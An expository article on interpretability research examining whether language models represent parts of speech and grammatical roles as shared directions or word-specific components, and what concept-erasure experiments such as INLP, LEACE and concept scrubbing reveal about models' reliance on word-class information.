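The hidden state for "walk" in "they walk to work" could be the sum of a part for the word and a part shared by all verbs. The change from noun to verb would then be the same for "walk", "dance" and "drink". Alternatively, the change could differ from word to word. A shared verb part would make the category explicit in the fourth sense. Neither a probe's accuracy nor a count of latents is enough to distinguish these possibilities, because both measures can give good results for a mixture of the two.

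Linguists ask a similar question about which expressions people store whole. Speakers must store idioms this way because they can't work out the meaning from the parts. Joan Bybee and later Adele Goldberg argued that speakers also store frequent expressions that are regular. If so, "walk" as a verb might have its own representation even if it were entirely predictable. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, looked for such representations inside language models. Two of them, Houghton and Kapatsinski, had already shown that a model that only memorises can make predictions that look abstract, so the team examined the hidden states directly.

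### Word, class and remainder

The method starts with averages. For a word *i* and a class *c*, *M*[*i*, *c*] is the average hidden state over all the word's occurrences in that class. Each average then splits into four parts:

*M*[*i*, *c*] = *μ* + *α*(*i*) + *β*(*c*) + *γ*(*i*, *c*)

The grand mean, *μ*, is the average over all words and classes. The item component, *α*(*i*), is the word's average minus the grand mean, and the class component, *β*(*c*), is the class's average minus the grand mean. The interaction, *γ*(*i*, *c*), is the remainder. Statisticians call this a two-way analysis of variance. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2023) had used a similar split to separate a token's position in a text from the text's topic.

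Here is the calculation for two words, with two numbers per vector and a grand mean of (1, 0.5).

| | Average *M* | Item *α* | Class *β* | Interaction *γ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk, noun | (3, 1) | (2, −0.5) | (0, 1.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| walk, verb | (3, −1) | (2, −0.5) | (0, −1.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| dance, noun | (−1, 3) | (−2, 0.5) | (0, 1.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| dance, verb | (−1, −1) | (−2, 0.5) | (0, −1.5) | (0, −0.5) |

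The two nouns average (1, 2), and this average minus the grand mean is (0, 1.5). "Walk" averages (3, 0), and this average minus the grand mean is (2, −0.5). Adding both differences to the grand mean predicts (3, 1.5) for "walk" as a noun. The actual average is (3, 1), so the interaction is (0, −0.5).

Adding up the squared lengths in each column lets us compare the sizes of the components. The totals are 17 for the item, 9 for the class and 1 for the interaction, or 63, 33 and 4 percent of the sum.

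With only two classes, we can think of the interaction more simply, in terms of the step from noun to verb. That step changes the second number by −2 for "walk" and by −4 for "dance". The class component captures the average step, −3, and the interaction captures how far each word's step departs from that average. These two steps differ only in length, but in a larger space they could also point in different directions. If the step were the same for every word, as in the simple toy vectors from the first section, the interaction would be zero. In the tangled vectors, the steps for "walk" and "dance" were opposite, so the class component would be zero and the interaction would account for the whole difference between noun and verb.

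### Seventy-eight words in six models

Houghton and colleagues combined six collections of English sentences tagged with Universal Dependencies, totaling about 706,000 words. They kept the 78 word forms that occurred at least ten times as a noun and at least ten times as a verb. They counted "walk" and "walking" separately because the two have different starting vectors.

The models came from two families that generate text from left to right. OPT-BabyLM models learn from 20 passes over 100 million words of the sort of language available to children. Pythia models learn from about a hundred times as much text. The team used three sizes from each family, ranging from 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters (weights).

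A typical word had only 18 occurrences in each class, so its averages still contained chance variation from the particular sentences, which tends to collect in leftover terms like the interaction. The analysis therefore split the occurrences in half, estimated each component in both halves, and multiplied the two estimates instead of squaring one. Suppose the true interaction is (0, −0.5), with a squared length of 0.25, and noise turns it into (0.3, −0.7) in one half and (−0.2, −0.4) in the other. The squared lengths are 0.58 and 0.20, but the dot product is 0.3 × (−0.2) + (−0.7) × (−0.4) = 0.22. Noise in one half is unrelated to noise in the other, so it cancels on average. In a test on artificial vectors with a known interaction of 10 percent, the method returned 10 percent even when contexts varied 50 times as much as words and classes did.

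These are the results at the last layer. The second column of results comes from the same analysis of 49 nouns that occurred as both subjects and objects.

| | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| *Share of the word-by-class structure* | | |
| Item | 66–85% | 83–90% |
| Class | 5–10% | 4–8% |
| Interaction | 10–24% | 5–9% |
| *Share of all variation between occurrences* | | |
| Class | 1.5–3% | 1–3% |
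| Interaction | 3–8% | 2–3% |
| Context | 56–72% | 58–71% |

(The article's running text swaps the two ranges for the class share of the word-by-class structure, but its detailed tables agree on the ones above.)

Context accounts for most of the differences between occurrences, and the word itself accounts for most of the rest. In the starting vectors, the interaction between word and class makes up under 1 percent of the word-by-class structure, as expected when "walk" has a single entry for its noun and verb uses. Both the interaction and the class component grow through the layers.

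Separability depends on the relative size of the class component and the interaction, which together make up the step from noun to verb. In all six models the interaction is larger. The figures imply that the shared class component accounts for between 25 and 41 percent of the squared length of the steps. So verbs share a component, but well over half of the difference between "walk" the noun and "walk" the verb is particular to "walk".

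The shared part is smaller in Pythia, at 25 to 28 percent, than in OPT-BabyLM, at 31 to 41 percent. Bybee and Goldberg might expect this, since each word appears far more often in Pythia's training data. But the two families were also trained on different kinds of text, so the amount may not be the reason.

### A shared direction that is not the whole difference

The class direction is nearly perpendicular to word identity. Only 0.35 to 0.67 percent of the item component's squared length lies along it, compared with about 6 percent in the small example above. Removing the class direction from the hidden states would therefore leave more than 99 percent of the item component intact. The two are not exactly independent, though, because the overlap is 4 to 11 times what a random direction would give.

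Perpendicularity matters because a class direction at right angles to the word directions gives a reading that doesn't depend on the particular word. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves a related result about image models. Suppose linear classifiers learn to recognise properties from some combinations, such as a cat on a person, and must then recognise them in every other combination, whichever examples they learned from. The model's vectors then have to be sums of one component per property, with the components for different properties at right angles. In the language models, the components for word and class are close to right angles, but the vectors are much further from being simple sums.

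Houghton and colleagues also removed the shared class direction from every hidden state at the last layer of the largest model in each family, a basic form of concept erasure. They then trained a separate linear probe for each word to tell its noun uses from its verb uses. The probes were right 90 percent of the time for OPT-BabyLM and 94 percent for Pythia, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When the researchers shuffled the noun and verb labels within each word, accuracy fell to 51 and 50 percent.

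The two results are compatible because every word had its own probe. Removing the average step takes the same direction out of every word's vectors, but leaves the part of the step that is specific to "walk" or "dance". A probe trained only on "walk" can still use that part. A single probe for all the words would have little information for separating nouns from verbs, because the two classes now have the same average vector. The class therefore remains easy to read when the word is already known, as it was with the tangled vectors.

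It is less clear what information the probes use. They classify representations of individual occurrences, which carry information about the sentence as well as the interaction. A noun often follows "the" and a verb often follows "to", so information about the previous word could be enough to tell nouns from verbs.

Houghton and colleagues tested a version of this worry. They trained a linear map to predict a word's hidden state from the hidden state of the word before it, using only words outside the 78. The map reproduced between 11 and 21 percent of the interaction for the 78 words, and a nonlinear map did hardly any better. Most of the interaction must therefore come from how the model combines the particular word with its context. This is good evidence about the averages, but they did not apply the same control to the probes. They also did not report the probes' accuracy before the removal,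 so we can't tell how much the shared direction had contributed.

A simpler explanation for much of the interaction is that words change meaning when they change class, some more than others. To "dance" is to do a dance, but to "ring" a bell is unrelated to a ring on a finger. Li, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Word class flexibility*, asked people to rate how similar the noun and verb meanings were for 138 common English words. "Dance" got the highest possible score and "ring" the lowest. They then averaged BERT's hidden states for each word's noun uses and for its verb uses, and measured the distance between the two averages. These distances matched the human ratings better than distances between vectors that ignore context.

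If words also change meaning between noun and verb, the step from one to the other will differ from word to word, even in a model that represents the category "verb" the same way for every word. The interaction would then partly reflect meaning rather than grammar. The control for context can't rule this out, because working out which meaning of "ring" is intended also depends on the word.

The interaction partly overlaps with the item and class components. Between 11 and 24 percent of it lies in the space they span, 3.5 to 10 times the share expected by chance. Houghton and colleagues conclude that models represent abstract and word-specific information together, rather than on separate axes. That seems too strong as an overall description, since at least three quarters of the interaction lies outside that space.

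### Subjects and objects

"Dog" is the subject in "the dog barked" and the object in "she saw the dog", but it is a noun with the same meaning in both. If changes of meaning cause much of the interaction, the interaction should be smaller here. It is smaller, at 5 to 9 percent of the structure, which is about the size of the class component. The shared part makes up 37 to 52 percent of the step from subject to object. Houghton and colleagues suggest that part of speech may be more closely tied to individual words than grammatical role is.

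The subject direction is about as close to perpendicular to word identity as the verb direction is. With the subject direction removed, probes for single words still identified the role correctly 80 percent of the time in OPT-BabyLM and 84 percent in Pythia. The task is harder for these models because they process text from left to right. An English subject usually comes before its verb, so when the model reaches "dog" there is often very little context for identifying its role.

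### Interactions that the data did not contain

No real word is regular enough to show whether a fully predictable combination gets a representation of its own. Houghton and colleagues therefore invented languages in which they controlled what was predictable. Each had 60 word forms, 4 classes and 400 contexts. A formula gave the probability of each possible next token:

*P*(next token) = softmax(3[*w*₁ · item + *w*₂ · class + *w*₃ · interaction + *w*₄ · context])

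Each of the four terms contributes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the weights determine how much each term counts. If *w*₃ is zero, the effects of a word and its class add up, and the combination of "walk" and "verb" has no extra effect. Small networks with a single hidden layer learned to predict these probabilities. Some used ReLU, a nonlinear step that replaces negative values in the hidden layer with zero, and others did not.

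The ReLU networks formed interactions even when *w*₃ was zero. In the widest networks, the interaction was typically only about half a percent the size of the word-by-class structure. Across all runs with *w*₃ at zero, however, it was reliably above zero in 45 percent, compared with about 5 percent expected by chance. The purely linear networks could not form interactions, because a linear network turns a sum of separate contributions into another such sum.

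ReLU can make the effect of switching from noun to verb depend on the word. Suppose a hidden unit adds 1 from "walk" or 3 from "dance" to 0 from "noun" or −2 from "verb". For "walk", the total is 1 as a noun and −1 as a verb, which ReLU turns into 1 and 0. For "dance", the totals are 3 and 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Switching from noun to verb therefore lowers the output by 1 for "walk" and by 2 for "dance", although "verb" contributes −2 in both cases.

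Training may even favour such mixtures. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) gave ReLU networks four examples whose first two numbers were arranged like the tangled vectors, plus a third number that was Δ for one class and −Δ for the other. The third number alone separates the classes whenever Δ is above zero. But when Δ was below about 0.82, the networks learned as if they had a separate pathway for each of the four examples, because that solution was faster to learn. So a network can treat every combination as a special case even when a simple rule is available.

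With the invented languages, an interaction arose without irregular data, which answers the question about storage in principle. This does not explain why the interaction is so much larger in language models, at least 17 times as large for nouns and verbs and at least 8 times for subjects and objects. Pythia and OPT-BabyLM have many nonlinear layers rather than one, and English is certainly not additive, so either difference could be responsible. The result may also depend on the choice of ReLU. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, found that ReLU networks keep more of the structure of their inputs, while networks with tanh, another common nonlinear function, tend to organise their vectors by the outputs they have to produce.

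### Does a small share mean a small role?

With two classes, the class component occupies one direction in hidden states that have between 768 and 2,048 dimensions. It accounts for only 1.5 to 3 percent of the variation, but that is some 20 to 50 times as much as the average dimension carries.

The share of variance a feature accounts for is also a poor measure of its importance. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) describes small networks trained to compute two facts about a list of zeros and ones. The easy fact was the value of a particular entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned to compute both perfectly. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the layer just before the output, the easy fact accounted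 for over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one for about 5 percent. Shifting the vectors along the direction for the hard fact reversed the networks' answers about it without changing their other answers, so the answers about the hard fact depended on this component despite its small variance.

The same researchers trained transformers to answer questions about English sentences. Near the output, a noun's identity accounted for much more of the variance than whether it was singular or plural. They suggest that a property with many possible values needs more room than one with two. The comparison between 78 words and two classes is similar, so the item component would probably be much larger than the class component regardless of how much the model relied on each.

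In some models the mismatch is extreme. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found that two directions carry 90 percent of the variance in GPT-2 small's final hidden states. Nudging the hidden states along the eight directions with the most variance changed the model's predictions only about a fifth as much as nudging them along random directions. But in Pythia-70M, a smaller relative of the Pythia models above, the directions with the most variance were roughly the ones that mattered for prediction. The GPT-2 result therefore shows a risk of the method but isn't evidence about these six models. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, found a similar problem in the final step, where a model turns hidden states into scores for tokens. In several model families, the directions with the least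 effect on the scores changed the predictions more than random directions did.

Houghton and colleagues repeated the analysis on the models' scores for the next token. The class share for nouns and verbs rose from 5–10 percent to 12–15 percent, but for subjects and objects it did not rise consistently. The difference between nouns and verbs evidently matters more to the output than its share of the hidden state suggests. However, the analysis still only measures what varies with the class, so testing whether the model's predictions depend on the class component would require changing that component.

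### Small models and an unusual language

The largest of the six models has 1.4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the probes covered only one layer of two models. Li and Subramani give some reason to expect a similar pattern in models of up to 8 billion parameters, where word identity became harder to read in deeper layers while inflection stayed readable. But they did not measure an interaction, so nobody knows whether the interaction shrinks or grows in much larger models. Comparing the three sizes does not help much, because the interaction for nouns and verbs neither rises nor falls steadily with size in either family, and for subjects and objects it rises steadily only in OPT-BabyLM.

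The study is also limited by its choice of 78 words, all of which English speakers regularly use as both nouns and verbs. The method requires such words, so it cannot be used on words with only one class, such as "mango" or "algorithm". The study did not include adjectives.

Of the 37 languages that Li and colleagues compared, English had the highest proportion of nouns that also serve as verbs, at 25 percent. In Czech the figure was 0.4 percent. In languages where nouns and verbs take different endings, a noun and a verb with the same stem are usually different word forms with different starting vectors, so a model could tell them apart before processing any context.

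## What happens when part-of-speech information is removed

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed testing whether a model uses part-of-speech information by erasing it from the hidden states, letting the model finish its computation, and measuring how much worse it predicts words. If the model uses word classes to choose words, its predictions should get worse. This test is more direct than measuring the size of the class component in a hidden state, because a model may not rely on that component even if it is large.

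Almost any change to a hidden state does some harm. Erasing part-of-speech information therefore has to lower accuracy more than erasing the same number of random directions does before we can conclude that the model uses that information.

### Three ways to erase a word class

In the toy vectors from the first section, "walk" was (2, 1) as a noun and (2, −1) as a verb, while "dance" was (−1, 1) as a noun and (−1, −1) as a verb. Deleting the second number leaves 2 for both uses of "walk" and −1 for both uses of "dance", so we can still tell which word it is but not whether it is a noun or a verb.

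In a real model nobody knows in advance which directions to delete. Researchers have used three methods to find them.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict part-of-speech tags, deletes the directions that the classifier uses, and repeats this on what is left until a new classifier does hardly any better than always guessing the most common tag. For BERT and a set of 12 coarse tags, Elazar and colleagues needed 22 rounds, which removed 264 directions from the model's 768-dimensional hidden states.

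Mean projection needs no classifiers. For each class, it takes the average hidden state of the words in that class and subtracts the average of all other words. It then deletes the 12 resulting directions in one step. In the toy example, the average noun is (0.5, 1) and the average verb is (0.5, −1), so the direction is (0, 2) and deleting it removes the second number.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) relies on a theorem by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023). They proved that linear probes can't learn anything about the classes if and only if every class has the same average vector. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear probe's scores are weighted sums, so its average score over all nouns equals its score for the average noun vector. If nouns and verbs have the same average vector, their average scores are the same too. Any remaining variation in the scores can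 only add to the probe's expected loss, so the lowest expected loss comes from ignoring the vector.

Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that moves the vectors the least, in mean squared distance:

*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − E[*x*])

Here E[*x*] is the average of all the vectors. *W* "whitens" the data, or rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. *P* keeps only the part of the whitened vector that correlates with the tags, and *W*⁺ undoes the whitening. Subtracting the result from *x* removes that part.

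For the noun "walk", *x* is (2, 1) and the average of the four vectors is (0.5, 0), so the difference is (1.5, 1). Whitening divides the first number by 1.5, which gives (1, 1). Only the second number correlates with the class, so *P* sets the first to 0, giving (0, 1). Undoing the whitening doesn't change this vector, and subtracting it from *x* gives (2, 0).

This case is easy because each word is a noun as often as it is a verb. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* why correlations between properties make erasure harder. In their example, a model uses "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, so grammatical number can be inferred from the verb alone. Erasing all information about number would then also require erasing which verb was used.

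Something milder happens if "walk" is a verb in three of its four occurrences and "dance" is a noun in three of its four.

| Occurrence | Times | Original | Second number deleted | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk, noun | 1 | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | (2.75, 0) |
| walk, verb | 3 | (2, −1) | (2, 0) | (1.25, 0) |
| dance, noun | 3 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−0.25, 0) |
| dance, verb | 1 | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (−1.75, 0) |
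| *Average noun* | | (−0.25, 1) | (−0.25, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| *Average verb* | | (1.25, −1) | (1.25, 0) | (0.5, 0) |

Deleting the second number is no longer enough, because a probe can predict the class from the word. LEACE makes the noun and verb averages equal by adding 0.75 to the first number of every noun and subtracting 0.75 from the first number of every verb. A linear probe trained in the usual way then predicts the class no better than chance.

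The table also shows two weaknesses that affect every experiment below. First, LEACE has changed the number that identifies the word, so a later layer that uses this number to identify the word will get a slightly wrong value. Second, the four edited vectors are still all different, with nouns and verbs alternating along the line, so a nonlinear function could recover the class perfectly.

### Erasing the tags from BERT's last layer

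Elazar and colleagues applied INLP to the last layer of BERT-base, then had the model output each word of a sentence. The model could see the words, so the task was mostly copying, and its normal accuracy was 94.1 percent. Erasing the 12 coarse part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy to 61.9 percent, while erasing 264 random directions lowered it only to 89.7 percent.

They also checked whether the missing tags alone could explain the loss. They attached the correct tag to each erased hidden state, as an extra list of 32 numbers, and retrained the output step. Accuracy rose to 97.3 percent, which is higher than the original figure because retraining itself helps. Doing the same with intact hidden states adds 3 to 4 points.

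Probe accuracy predicted these effects poorly. Linear probes found the starts and ends of phrases with 85 and 83 percent accuracy, yet erasing the phrase boundaries made BERT's predictions very slightly better. Across six properties, including parts of speech, names and grammatical relations, the correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure was close to zero. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the phrase boundary result shows that a model can contain information that a probe can read but the model's output step doesn't use.

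The weak point of this experiment is INLP, which removed about a third of BERT's directions. Elazar and colleagues acknowledged that its classifiers could rely on anything that correlates with the tags. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with all three erasers. It also included the condition in which the word is masked, so that BERT has to infer it from the context, as in training. Each pair in the table gives the accuracy after erasing the coarse tags and after erasing the same number of random directions.

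| Eraser | Directions removed | Word visible (normally 94.1%) | Word masked (normally 57.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, Elazar and colleagues | 264 or 240 | 61.9, 89.7 | 33.3, 54.6 |
| INLP, repeated | 240 | 73.0, 90.2 | 33.3, 54.3 |
| Mean projection | 12 | 86.9, 94.1 | 48.6, 56.9 |
| LEACE | 12 | 90.2, 94.0 | 50.4, 56.7 |

Mean projection and LEACE, the gentler methods, removed part-of-speech information at least as thoroughly as INLP. When the word was visible, probes for the coarse tags got 24 to 26 percent right after either one, and 34 percent after INLP. Always guessing the most common tag gets 32 percent.

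So the loss of word-class information that a linear probe can read accounts for less than half of the original 32-point drop. The rest probably comes from other information that INLP removed. But INLP deleted 20 times as many directions as LEACE, so it could also have removed word-class information that can only be read nonlinearly. LEACE leaves such information in place, as the toy example showed.

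With a finer set of 45 tags, INLP gave no usable result. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues had to remove 765 directions, nearly the whole space, before the classifiers failed, and removing 765 random directions did even more harm. Accuracy fell to 65.4 percent with mean projection and 71.0 percent with LEACE, but stayed at about 94 percent with random erasure. They reported a single run of each experiment, but gaps of this size are unlikely to be due to chance.

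The better methods therefore still give evidence that BERT uses part-of-speech information in its last step, but the effect is much smaller than it first appeared, at least for the coarse tags. Erasing those tags makes BERT miss 11 to 15 percent of the masked words it would otherwise have got right.

### Determiners suffer more than nouns

The average conceals large differences between classes. These are Elazar and colleagues' results for masked words, again with INLP.

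| Class of the masked word | Normal accuracy | Random directions erased | Coarse tags erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle | 96.4 | 95.7 | 18.7 |
| Determiner | 82.3 | 83.5 | 16.6 |
| Conjunction | 78.0 | 72.9 | 4.3 |
| Preposition or postposition | 73.8 | 72.2 | 37.9 |
| Pronoun | 70.3 | 61.9 | 33.2 |
| Verb | 46.7 | 44.9 | 35.0 |
| Adjective | 46.4 | 42.6 | 34.6 |
| Noun | 42.9 | 38.9 | 34.3 |

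Compared with random erasure, erasing part-of-speech information lowered BERT's accuracy by 67 points on determiners and 69 on conjunctions, but only 10 on verbs, 8 on adjectives and 5 on nouns. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found the same contrast with two gentler methods, mean projection and LEACE. Accuracy on determiners fell by 68 points with both methods, and accuracy on conjunctions fell by 80 with mean projection and 60 with LEACE. Accuracy on verbs did not change, while accuracy on nouns fell by 5 points with mean projection and rose by 1 with LEACE. Their percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 117 nouns, 52 verbs, 34 determiners and as few as 5 conjunctions, so the exact sizes of these changes are unreliable.

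Elazar and colleagues also erased one distinction at a time, such as the one between nouns and all other words. Erasing the noun distinction lowered accuracy on all words from 57.0 to 55.8 percent, hardly more than random erasure did. Erasing the determiner distinction lowered it to 51.0 percent.

Removing information about the category "noun" may have little effect on BERT's predictions even if BERT normally uses that information. Knowing that a missing word is a determiner leaves only a few candidates, but knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands, and BERT must use the topic and the neighbouring words to choose between them. Evidence that the missing word is "mango" also establishes that it is a noun, so separate information about its class may be redundant.

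After erasure, BERT's errors also went mainly in one direction, with open-class words replacing grammatical ones. In three of the sentences, "and" became "rotate", "of" became "say" and "a" became "final". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT predicted a noun or verb 200 times before erasure and 3,982 times afterwards. A bias towards open-class words greatly reduces accuracy on determiners but has almost no effect on accuracy for nouns.

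Accuracy on the exact word also misses confusion between word classes, which is what the experiment is meant to detect. If erasure led BERT to predict a verb where it had previously predicted a wrong noun, the score would not change. Counting how often BERT predicts a verb where a noun belongs would be a better test for open classes.

### Erasing the tags at every layer

Removing part-of-speech information at the last layer reveals little about how a model computes its predictions. Only the output step remains, and earlier layers may already have made full use of the word's part of speech.

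Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove part-of-speech information at every layer of seven models that generate text from left to right, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. An edit at one layer changes the vectors that reach the next, so an eraser fitted to the intact model may fail at later layers. They therefore started at the lowest layer, fitted an eraser to its input, applied it, ran the edited vectors through the layer, and fitted the next eraser to the output. They did not use INLP because it would have damaged so much other information that the models would have produced gibberish.

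A tagging program supplied the part-of-speech labels. Belrose and colleagues fitted the erasers to about 4 million tokens of the kind of text that each model had trained on, then measured the loss on another 4 million.

Loss is in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode one byte (roughly one English letter) using the model's predictions. The last column shows the loss for a simple baseline that uses only how common each token is and ignores the context. SAL (spectral attribute removal) is an older linear eraser.

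| Model | Intact | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
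| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Removing part-of-speech information severely increased LLaMA 7B's loss, from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Over five letters, the typical probability the model assigns to the correct text fell from about 1 in 11 to 1 in 400. Erasing random directions at every layer made no measurable difference. Belrose and colleagues conclude that these models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information.

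The Pythia results are hard to interpret because three of the four models did worse than a baseline that ignores context. A model that had lost only its word classes should still beat that baseline, since it could use the topic of the text and the preceding words. The larger Pythia models seem to have broken down more generally, perhaps because the edited vectors no longer resembled the vectors their layers had processed in training. Their losses therefore can't measure how much they rely on parts of speech.

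The LLaMA models stayed well below the baseline, so their results are more informative. They still call for caution, because the increase in loss depends on the erasure method. SAL and LEACE both guarantee that linear probes learn nothing about the tags, but SAL raised LLaMA 7B's loss by 2.55 bits, compared with 1.04 for LEACE. The extra 1.51 bits must come from damage to other information. Belrose and colleagues point out that using SAL alone would have led them to overestimate the role of parts of speech.

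The same reasoning applies to LEACE. It moves the representations at each layer by the smallest possible distance, but even a small move can do a lot of harm if it is along a direction that matters for prediction.

### Why one layer and every layer give such different results

Part of the difference comes from the task. In BERT's last layer, the erased tag belongs to the word that BERT is about to output, so the experiment tests whether a word's class helps the model name that word. In LLaMA and Pythia, the tag belongs to the word the model has just read, so concept scrubbing tests whether the classes of earlier words help the model predict the next one. Copying a visible word is also much easier than predicting an unknown one.

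But the number of layers matters too, because later layers can restore what an eraser removes. Elazar and colleagues erased the coarse tags from one layer of BERT at a time and then trained probes on the layers above it. With the words visible, the probes lost only 6 to 13 points when the tags were erased from any of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points when they were erased from a later layer. A visible word is a strong clue to its own class, so the remaining layers can easily recover it. When the words were masked and the tags were erased from the second layer, later probes never got above 42 percent.

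Other studies have also found that when researchers disable one component of a language model, later components often compensate, an effect called self-repair. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) found a similar effect during normal operation. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer added to the hidden state, and it reverses more when the previous layer added more. The study didn't test word classes, but its results are another reason not to assume that the information in one layer's hidden state reaches the rest of the model unchanged.

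Concept scrubbing prevents this recovery, at least for linearly readable information, because it erases the class again each time a layer restores it. Repeated erasure also gives errors more chances to accumulate. Accumulation alone can't explain the damage, since erasing random directions at every layer was almost harmless. But random directions are a lenient control, because class directions carry far more of the variation in hidden states. A stricter control would erase random tags like Hewitt and Liang's, which would also remove directions that help identify words.

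Results from removing part-of-speech information at a single layer also differ on where in BERT it matters most. Using LEACE, Belrose and colleagues found only mild effects up to layer 8 and the largest at layer 11 of 12. Using INLP, they found the largest effect at layer 6. Elazar and colleagues also used INLP, but found the largest effects at layer 11 for visible words and around layers 3 and 12 for masked words. If the late peak for visible words is right, part of speech matters most after the early layers where the pipeline view of BERT places part-of-speech tagging.

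### What linear erasers leave behind

Removing other information along with part of speech makes a model look more dependent on word classes than it is, while incomplete erasure makes it look less dependent. All three methods remove only what a linear probe can learn, and a transformer's nonlinear steps might still use what remains. In practice, Houghton and colleagues could still tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses after deleting the direction that all nouns and verbs share.

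Nobody knows the size of either error, so they can't be assumed to cancel out, and a measured drop in accuracy is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much the model depends on word classes.

Nonlinear erasers might reduce one of these errors, but Belrose and colleagues suspect that no method can prevent every nonlinear classifier from detecting the class without destroying other information, unless researchers know in detail how the data came about. A model could in principle make the class as hard to recover as an encrypted message. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports that earlier nonlinear methods remain vulnerable to nonlinear classifiers and measures how much useful information a more thorough method loses. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) offers an eraser with mathematical guarantees that hold under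 stated conditions. Both papers mainly study removing sensitive attributes such as gender from text representations, so they leave open how much nonlinear erasure of word classes would impair a model.

Changing a property may work better than deleting it. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches in BERT, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". An ideal edit would change the grammatical number of "boy" from singular to plural, or erase it, without affecting the number of "keys". Separate probes measured how close each method came to this ideal. No method did well at every layer, but changing the number was far more reliable than erasing it. The erasure methods tested were INLP and the related RLACE, so the result may be weaker evidence against LEACE.

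Changing a property also comes closer to testing the fifth sense of "explicit", which requires a model's predictions to change as they would for a word of a different class. Erasure can show that predictions get worse, but not that they would change in the right way. Guerner and colleagues used LEACE to find a single direction for the grammatical number of English verbs. By moving the hidden state along it, they could control whether two language models produced a singular or a plural verb. The same approach failed for grammatical gender in French. An equivalent test for word class would change "walk" from a noun to a verb in the hidden state and check whether the model continues the sentence accordingly.

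Belrose and colleagues also wanted to see concept scrubbing tried on properties narrower than part of speech. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, applied it to syntax in a small transformer they had trained to translate English into Japanese and to turn sentences into logical formulas. They looked at a part of the network that was over 90 percent accurate on sentences with an unfamiliar structure. Erasing either phrase boundaries or grammatical relations at every layer reduced its accuracy on the formulas to almost zero. In translation, erasing phrase boundaries had the same effect but erasing grammatical relations did not, so erasing a grammatical property at every layer evidently doesn't always destroy a network's output.

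### Evidence from newer models

BERT was released in 2018, and LLaMA and Pythia in 2023. Two experiments on newer models nearly repeat these tests, but neither erases part-of-speech tags and then measures the effect on predicted words.

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, worked with DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. They collected about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech and unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". For each sentence vector *X*, they averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same sequence to get *S*, and then deleted the direction of *S*:

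*X* − (*X*·*S* / |*S*|²)*S*

This resembles mean projection, except that the class is a whole sequence of tags. To measure the effect, they paired each sentence in one list with its grammatical twin in another, then checked whether close neighbours in one list had twins that were close neighbours in the other. The score is 1 if the nearest neighbours match perfectly and 0 if the lists are unrelated.

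When Acevedo and colleagues joined the vectors of each sentence's last six tokens end to end, the score was above 0.7 at every layer. Deleting the direction of *S* removed much of the similarity. Deleting the direction for a different sequence of tags had less effect in the early and late layers but a surprisingly strong effect in the middle layers. When they averaged the tokens of each sentence instead, the correct direction mattered more at every layer. They found similar results in Qwen2-7B and Gemma3-12B.

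Very large models therefore also encode sequences of word classes in a partly linear way that a simple deletion can disrupt. But the experiment measures only similarities between hidden states, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek-V3 needs this information to predict words.

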